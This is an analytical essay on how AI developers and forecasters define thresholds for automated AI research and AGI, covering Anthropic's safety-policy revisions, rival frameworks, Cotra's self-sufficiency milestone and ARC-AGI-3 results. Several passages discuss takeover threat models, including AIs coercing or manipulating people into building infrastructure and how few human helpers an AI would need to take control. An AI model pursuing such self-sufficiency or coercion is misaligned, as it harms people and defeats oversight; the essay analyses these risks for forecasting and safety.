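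Even the 27-fold figure is probably too high, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic's staff can therefore report large productivity gains while the company still denies that its progress has doubled. Anthropic clarified the wording in April, saying that some readers had taken version 3.0 to be about productivity.

Under the July revision, AI does not meet Anthropic's threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, and progress would slow from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI. If AI keeps it at 9-fold, AI has doubled the rate of progress, on a logarithmic scale, compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace could continue for as long as the two effects cancel out.

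That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but a measure of how much the company depends on AI would give earlier warning. In this example, the company depends on AI for half of its progress. If the supply of human ideas then stopped shrinking, or AI began improving faster than those ideas ran out, progress could accelerate sharply with AI already doing much of the work.

### What follows from being "highly capable"

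Anthropic calls a model *highly capable* if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It has several specific plans for that point, including:

- ambitious security projects aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats from both people and AI systems
- systematic tests of what Claude tends to do, with attempts to fool the tests
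- an internal team that finds ways around Claude's safeguards better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even hostile governments, or its own chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. It first separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry in version 3.0, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

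Anthropic's firm duty to delay now depends on its competitors as well as on how capable AI is. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is about to build one, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This duty ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must match their precautions and delay until it can do so.

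Neither duty applies in what may be the most likely situation, where at least one rival is close behind and takes fewer precautions. Anthropic promises to seriously consider pausing in that case, but it wouldn't have to. Version 2.2 had a narrower exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act.

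Crossing the threshold also makes outside review compulsory if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of its Risk Report. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company must then see an almost complete version and comment publicly, and Anthropic asks for those comments within 30 days. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if it decides the model hasn't, nobody outside has to check that decision unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands a review. The Trust helps oversee the company and can demand an outside review at any time.

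### The findings of August 2026

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, covered its models up to 15 July. A Benzinga article carried by Webull reports the main findings on automated research. AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe AI had doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before because models were saturating its most concrete tests. It concluded that none of its models crossed the threshold, and rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February.

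The strongest model Anthropic assessed was one it called Model 2, which it uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. The forum proposal counts only publicly accessible services, so Model 2 would not have counted.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August findings, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2 on what it calls "the test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers". These scores measure something much narrower than the share of the research staff each model could replace, though they are easy to misread that way.

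The scores come from CoBench, a set of problems that Anthropic's staff ran into and solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and its score is the share it diagnoses correctly. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so the scores understate the share of the original problems a model can diagnose. For example, if Anthropic had removed half of the original problems and Model 2 could solve all of those, its 62.8% on the rest would mean that it could diagnose about 81% of the full set.

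Like SWE-bench, CoBench starts from problems that somebody has already noticed, so it leaves out much of a researcher's job, such as choosing what to study. A high CoBench score is therefore necessary, or nearly so, for replacing the research staff, but not sufficient. The 85% figure is a judgement about where replacement would begin.

According to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers had also started to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic could explain away all but one of the less confident answers to a similar question. If the entry-level threshold had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have found it much harder to rule out.

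For the doubling test, Anthropic tracked its models on a general index of AI ability. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the index showed progress speeding up, though by less than the required doubling. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed that jump to causes other than AI's help with research. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the index with how fast AI seemed to be improving in practice.

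Anthropic describes the doubling test as a possible early warning. Its greatest fear is that AI research will speed itself up until effective computing power grows between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly three to ten times the normal rate of progress, which Anthropic's worked example puts at 9-fold growth a year. A threshold set at twice the normal rate is below that range but may not leave much time, since the same process that doubled the rate could soon triple it.

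The August report also partly addressed METR's objection about other fields. Anthropic asked whether AI was speeding up work in robotics, biotechnology, energy, computer chips, weapons and other areas, and mostly found it was too early to see large effects. But the evidence was thin. For example, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which makes the August conclusion look less secure. The estimate is at the doubling threshold and would easily meet the requirement that automation plausibly explains much of the change. Anthropic could still reasonably conclude that no model had crossed the threshold, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace of the past and the test also depends on whether further acceleration is likely. Anthropic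 must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the one after August is due by February 2027.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine measures of what AI can do with measures of how fast research is moving, but they set different thresholds.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. AI could reach this level without replacing any researchers, because the level measures how much AI helps them. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress so fast that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

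Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 distinguishes an acceleration level from an automation level. AI reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

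The three companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same AI. An AI that doubled the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. One that could replace Google's researchers at four times their cost would be within Anthropic's cost allowance but probably not Google DeepMind's. The phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, which an AI might be able to replace quite early, or whichever team one picks, which is nearly as demanding as replacing the whole research staff.

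The companies' promised responses matter at least as much as the thresholds that trigger them. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards the model needed. This is a much stronger response than Anthropic now commits to, but it applies at a much later threshold, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

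### Whether thresholds retreat as AI approaches them

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies change their thresholds when a model is about to cross one without seeming dangerous. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. On this view, companies rely more on their judgement at the time than on the written threshold. Such policies were originally meant to settle in advance what would happen, so that a company under commercial pressure couldn't talk itself out of it.

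The dates give this charge some support. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out. It published version 3.1 five days before the system card for Mythos Preview, and version 3.4 one week before the cut-off for the August Risk Report. The July change also settled an open question in a way that made the threshold harder to reach.

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities called for stronger safeguards. The same revision replaced a rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one field to show that margin, and said that nobody could yet predict such margins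 with confidence.

However, Anthropic's reasons are better than the dates suggest. The survey showed that the entry-level threshold was hard to measure, and reaching it would have changed little because Opus 4.6 already had the stronger security it required and Anthropic was already writing about sabotage risks as though the model had crossed it. The confusion between productivity and progress was also real, and leaving it in place would have let Anthropic later choose whichever reading suited it.

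But those reasons justify clarifying the entry-level threshold or adding another one, not removing it without a replacement. In versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements, but it hadn't added any by July. For AI research, the policy now has no fixed point between a useful coding assistant and AI that can replace the entire research staff at which anything must change.

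Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he thinks they should need much stronger grounds when a model is close to the threshold. A company could do this by judging its next model under both the old wording and the new, and publishing both results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, outsiders could see what the revision had changed and decide whether they believed the company's explanation. Anthropic already publishes every version of its policy and a list of changes, so it would only need to apply the old version once more.

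## Removing the humans: adequacy, parity, supremacy and self-sufficient AI

Anthropic's substitution test is whether AI could do all the work of one company's research staff. In spring 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, asked a similar question about whole sectors of the economy in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence: how far would a sector's output fall if people could no longer do any work in it?

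In every major sector, removing the humans would always have cut output by 100%. Cotra guesses that returning to medieval farming methods would cut yields by well over 90%, but if nobody could farm, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and yields would fall to zero. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the output depends on having both people and machines.

Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen if the humans in a sector were removed. AI reaches *adequacy* when the sector would still produce something, however slowly and wastefully. It reaches *parity*, in her sense, when the sector would lose more from removing its AIs than from removing its humans. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person paired with a chess program does best by accepting every move it suggests,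 so including the person uses resources without improving play.

She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expects these two sectors to determine how fast the others progress.

| Threshold | If the humans stopped work | Cotra's forecast for AI research | Cotra's forecast for AI production |
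|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output stays above zero | Within a couple of years, if not already | After supremacy in research |
| Cotra's parity | Output falls less than it would without the AIs | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Within a year of her parity | After her parity |

Redwood Research gives the two calendar dates as her medians. Ryan Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a version of production that also includes winning wars.

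The gap between two medians can overstate the delay a forecaster expects between two milestones. Greenblatt's median for AI that outdoes top experts at remote work is about three and a half years later than his median for Cotra's parity in research. But if AI reaches her parity before 2035, he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, pushing the later median back. The two and a half years between Cotra's medians may similarly overstate the delay she expects.

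Greenblatt also specifies some details that would be needed for a bet. On his reading, giving up the AIs means going back to the AI of 2020, and the humans are everyone at the leading AI company who can program or has done machine-learning research. AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder is close to Cotra's parity applied only to software engineers.

### A worked example

The distance between these thresholds depends on how well AI and people can stand in for each other. As an illustration, and not an estimate for any real sector, let output be

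*Y* = (0.5√*H* + 0.5√*A*)²

where *H* is human labour, fixed at 1, and *A* is AI labour. When *A* is also 1, output is 1. Removing either side leaves 0.25, a loss of 75%, so this is the edge of Cotra's parity. With any more AI labour, the sector would miss the AIs more than the people.

Cotra's earlier definition of fully automated AI research allowed a loss of at most 25% from removing the humans. In this example, *A* would have to be about 42 to meet that definition. Greenblatt's definition of full automation allows a loss of only about 5%, which would require an *A* of nearly 1,500.

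How much this matters for a forecast depends on how fast AI labour grows. Going from 1 to 42 takes more than five years if it doubles every year, but 14 months if it grows 25-fold a year. Greenblatt seems to expect growth closer to the fast case. He gives Cotra's parity in research a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%, which implies that if AI has reached parity by then, there is a nearly nine in ten chance that it has also reached full automation. Someone who expects slower growth could agree with him about when AI will reach parity but expect full automation years later than he does.

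AI never reaches supremacy in this example, because people always add a little to output. Removing them would raise output only if working with them also reduced it, for example because AIs spent time waiting for approval or explaining what they had done. If this loss were 10% of joint output, the sector would produce more without people once *A* passed about 340. Cotra's definition does count such losses, including the food people need to stay alive.

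The example also assumes adequacy, because in it even a tiny amount of AI labour produces something by itself. In farming, a tiny amount alone would produce nothing, and the same may be true of AI research.

### Parity with a doubled research staff

The 25-fold growth rate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that each year the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold and running a model of given ability was becoming ten times as efficient. The paper defines parity differently, saying that AI reaches *AI-human cognitive parity* when it contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

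If AIs and people were perfect substitutes, MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition would be met at the same point as Cotra's parity. In the worked example it is met much earlier, when *A* is only about 0.17. Removing the AIs would then halve output, but removing the people would cut it by 91%. A tool that doubled every researcher's output but could do nothing alone would also meet the definition, though it would not even be adequate in Cotra's sense.

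Their definition suits their purpose of estimating when research will speed up. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so while AI contributes little, even very fast growth in AI labour barely changes the total. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers, it accounts for most of the growth in total research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Their argument depends little on whether AI could then continue the research without people, but that question matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

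An older term, *transformative AI*, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a definition that doesn't compare AI with people. Cotra used it in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and when developers would have that much. Her median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

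Defining AI by its effects focuses on what people care about, regardless of whether the AI works like a person or covers every job. But observers can confirm that AI is transformative only once the transformation is under way, which is too late for a warning. The definition also doesn't specify what kind of AI would cause the transformation. A forecaster could expect transformative AI in 2035 because of tools that make scientists far more productive, or because of AI that has replaced the scientists.

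### If every human died

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AIs *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. AI that had reached supremacy in research might still fail this test, because its data centres would soon lose power without human electricians.

To stay running, the AIs would need robots to repair power plants, buildings and chips. They could at first grow by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations.

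Self-sufficiency is therefore close to adequacy in AI production, with the added requirement that the AI population keep growing. In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficiency might arrive within five years and more likely than not within ten. Her later forecast for parity in production, with a median of mid-2032, suggests an earlier date. AI must reach adequacy before it can reach parity as she defines it, because if removing the humans would stop production, removing the AIs could not do more damage.

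This milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. If AI could run power plants but utilities still employed people to do it, the AIs might not survive without those people. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage for forecasting. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as they can, or at most a couple of years later. If another forecaster expects a much longer delay, she wants the forecasts to show that disagreement.

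The main reason to track self-sufficiency is its connection to human extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop running, so AIs that meant to cause human extinction and survive it would need to become self-sufficient first.

Cotra concedes, though, that AIs wouldn't need to be self-sufficient to take control, and that they might get the infrastructure they lacked by manipulating or coercing people into building it. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, the time until AIs are visibly in charge, and the time until everyone is dead. Only the last requires AIs to be self-sufficient. According to Mother Jones, by November 2026 Cotra was warning that AIs produced by a feedback loop in AI research could "very easily overpower human civilization". If she is right, the research milestones are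 more useful as a warning than the production ones.

### Lee's doubts about robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

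Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly in the physical world even after they work. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

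Humanoid robots have further to go. Lee doubts that their hands come close to human ones, which have many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. He also says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He expects that building between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots will take another 10 to 20 years once a good prototype exists.

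Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly, and manufacturers could then scale up production along a predictable curve, as they did with solar panels and batteries.

Even on that view, the number of robots needed matters. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears used in robot joints, currently limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is roughly 30 times current output, so factories now make about 17,000 a year. If output doubled every year and the supply of gears kept up, factories would have built five million humanoids in a little over eight years and 100 million in 12 or 13. Cotra's ten years is therefore just about possible if a few million robots are enough and they don't wear out quickly, but it's too short if Lee's 100 million is right.

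Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

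Lee questions whether it would be so profitable, since a chip factory without workers saves their salaries but may not produce chips any faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained workers is one obstacle to expanding elsewhere. This argument is good when applied to chip factories, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable products they depend on indirectly. For those products, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any physical job.

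For many jobs, Lee expects a specialised machine to do 95–99% of the work, with a person nearby to carry parts to it or repair it. This arrangement could be cheaper than a humanoid for a long time, and it would leave people as a bottleneck in production. Cotra doesn't think AI has to rely on humanoids to become self-sufficient, because very intelligent AI might design tiny self-replicating machines that are partly biological. Lee suspects these would take decades to develop.

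### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra and Lee are closer to agreeing about an easier milestone, in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions to do the remaining physical work. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is spread around the world and someone has to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile.

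Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain and count how many people it can't do without. Her guess for the present is also tens of millions. The count would be hard to make, but it could fall gradually, whereas self-sufficiency has either arrived or not. It also tracks the danger fairly directly. An AI that needs a million cooperative people would have trouble controlling them all, but if it needs only a thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

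### Noticing adequacy

In spring 2026 Cotra thought that AI was probably not yet adequate at AI research. She expected that if agents replaced all the researchers, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still push AI forward a little over several years. No company will test this by removing its researchers, because even when AI first becomes adequate, handing over the work would still slow the company's progress almost to a stop.

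The experiments that come closest are much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real cafe and shop with AI managers. The cafe and shop still have human staff and suppliers, so they test whether a business can run without a human manager, which is much easier than running without any people.

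Researchers could instead go through the work task by task. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings should show where people are still needed. An average rating would be a poor guide to adequacy, though, because the research would stop if AI couldn't do even one essential task.

METR's investigation of Anthropic measured how much AI adds while the researchers are still there. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that METR compared test scores for all the company's models, including three unreleased ones, and ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that the company seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

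But a large speed-up doesn't establish adequacy, let alone Cotra's parity. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, removing the AIs would cut the pace by about 41%, so AI would have reached Cotra's parity only if it could keep up at least 59% of the present pace without any people. In the worked example, a speed-up of 1.7 times would mean that AI alone kept up only about 5%. If AI merely makes each researcher 1.7 times as productive, the measured speed-up would be the same, but AI alone would keep up none of the pace.

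Cotra wants AI companies to run randomised trials of their own internal tools, according to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*. A company could include a group of agents with no people, as in the trial for an automated coder, let them work without human help for two months, and check whether their results were still improving at the end. Two months would be long enough to test Cotra's prediction that the agents would get stuck within weeks, but too short to rule out the slow progress over years that she also thought possible.

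## Defining general capability by abilities instead of work

A definition of highly capable AI can also be based on abilities, such as reasoning and memory, instead of jobs. Psychologists measure people this way. An IQ test measures abilities that bookkeepers use, but it can't establish that somebody could keep a company's books.

### Ten abilities and one percentage

The most detailed definition of this kind is in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory by searching more than a century of test results for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities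 in the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory. Each of the remaining ten is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
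| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
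| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test an AI by hand with the best material available. The lack of a fixed set makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders could give the same AI different scores.

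The scores are badly out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model* was still using the 2025 figures in November. A newer score would have been useful in September, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to GPT-6 Astra by posting "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then arguing from the ten requirements in a bet he had made, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

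### What a zero on memory does to the score

An AI that could do everything on the list except store new memories would still score 90%. One of the memory tests is to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week, and an accountant who couldn't do that would need the same instructions every morning. Cotra made a similar objection to calling Claude Opus 4.5 AGI, saying that AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job.

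Developers get around the problem by giving a model more text to read at once or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a task depends on weeks of experience. They may underestimate the workarounds because, as Greenblatt pointed out, an AI that leaves good notes for its next copy can finish a long project without remembering any of it. Notes work less well for things nobody thinks to write down, such as which client dislikes phone calls.

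Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that an AI with no lasting memory deserves the points at all, since it may not be generally intelligent in any useful sense. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also argues against taking a simple average.

Other averages have their own problems. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of 0% because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. If that score rose to 1%, the total would rise to 39%. A contract could instead require a minimum score on every ability. GPT-5 would have met a minimum of 80% on three of the ten abilities.

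The weights are also arbitrary, as Hendrycks and colleagues more or less concede. Planning and drawing circles with a mouse are worth one point each. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the rest, it would score 74%. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on every ability. The weights therefore matter much more for deciding whether an AI has passed a threshold than for showing that AI has improved.

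### Levels instead of a total

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out in *Position* (2023), classifies an AI as narrow or general and grades its performance against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares an AI's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The framework does not add up how much work an AI could do.

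| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best chatbots as Emerging AGI, but considered them already Competent at short essays and simple code. They matched OpenAI's Charter definition to Virtuoso AGI, a much stricter reading than Dean Ball's. They also objected to defining AGI by economic value, because an AI has to be in use before it produces any. They thought demonstrating that an AI can do the tasks should be enough.

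The framework grades autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that these grades describe how people choose to use an AI rather than how well it can direct itself. Grading autonomy and capability separately is useful because an AI doesn't become less capable when a hospital makes a doctor approve its every decision. But an AI could also count as Competent AGI before anyone has shown that it can work alone, an ability the Charter requires.

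"Most cognitive tasks" is about as vague as the Charter's "most economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for later. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that generality is a matter of degree and needs five levels instead of two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that choosing the benchmarks, certifying the results and revising the levels all remain tied to Google DeepMind, which itself builds AI.

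*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the company's successor paper, deals with some of this. Its ten abilities include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Researchers would keep the test questions secret, have an independent party audit the results, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those people the AI beats on each ability.

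Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AI above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet this standard. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is larger, but still less than half.

So far the framework is only a plan, illustrated with hypothetical AI systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also found no general answer to whether an AI should be allowed to use tools during a test. A history test no longer measures an AI's memory if the AI can search the internet, but taking away its tools means testing a different system from the one people use. They suggest at least giving human participants the same tools.

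### Legg's minimal AGI and Hassabis's stricter standard

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who worked on both frameworks, uses two milestones, minimal AGI and full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

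In September 2026, Legg said it was too early to declare AGI and that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that by late November his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 was 65%.

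*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Legg co-wrote, places AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The comparison is with today's humans, because people become more capable as their technology improves. If the comparison weren't fixed to a date, people could in theory keep up with any AI by building an equally good one and using it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a far stricter standard for AGI. In remarks from January 2026 that Marcus quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he said AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's ability to devise general relativity and Mozart's or Picasso's to create a new kind of art. He also required the physical skill of elite athletes. AI that could replace nearly every office worker might still not meet this standard.

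Hassabis then thought AGI was five to ten years away. In April he still counted memory and continual learning among the unsolved problems, but by October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he expected AGI in two or three years. He now expects the harder milestone at about the time Legg, a year ago, expected the easier one. Marcus shares Hassabis's January definition but doesn't expect AGI this decade, so much of their disagreement is about the pace of progress.

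### Learning a game without instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation treats learning as the important ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The benchmark gives an AI simple games on a grid of coloured cells, without telling it the rules or the goal. In each game the AI has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on harder levels. It scores higher if it needs fewer moves. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world is little help.

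About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people could solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1%.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

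The first figure comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the second from The Decoder, and both September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The set-ups differ mainly in what the model retains from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

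The adapted score is better evidence of what the AI can do, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move and an employer would use whichever set-up works best. The standard set-up does allow a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. The gap between the scores also shows that memory is hard to treat as a fixed property of a model, since changing the software around the model can make so much difference.

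Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves needed. The move count leaves out thinking, though, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. That would be about $139 per game even if the run covered all 135 games in the benchmark, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 per game. An AI can therefore match human efficiency under this definition and still cost much more than a person.

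The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid projects, was 15.8% in July, before Astra's release. Comparing that rate with ARC-AGI-3 scores from November exaggerates how much slower progress on paid projects has been. It is fairer to compare one model's scores on different tests. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows.

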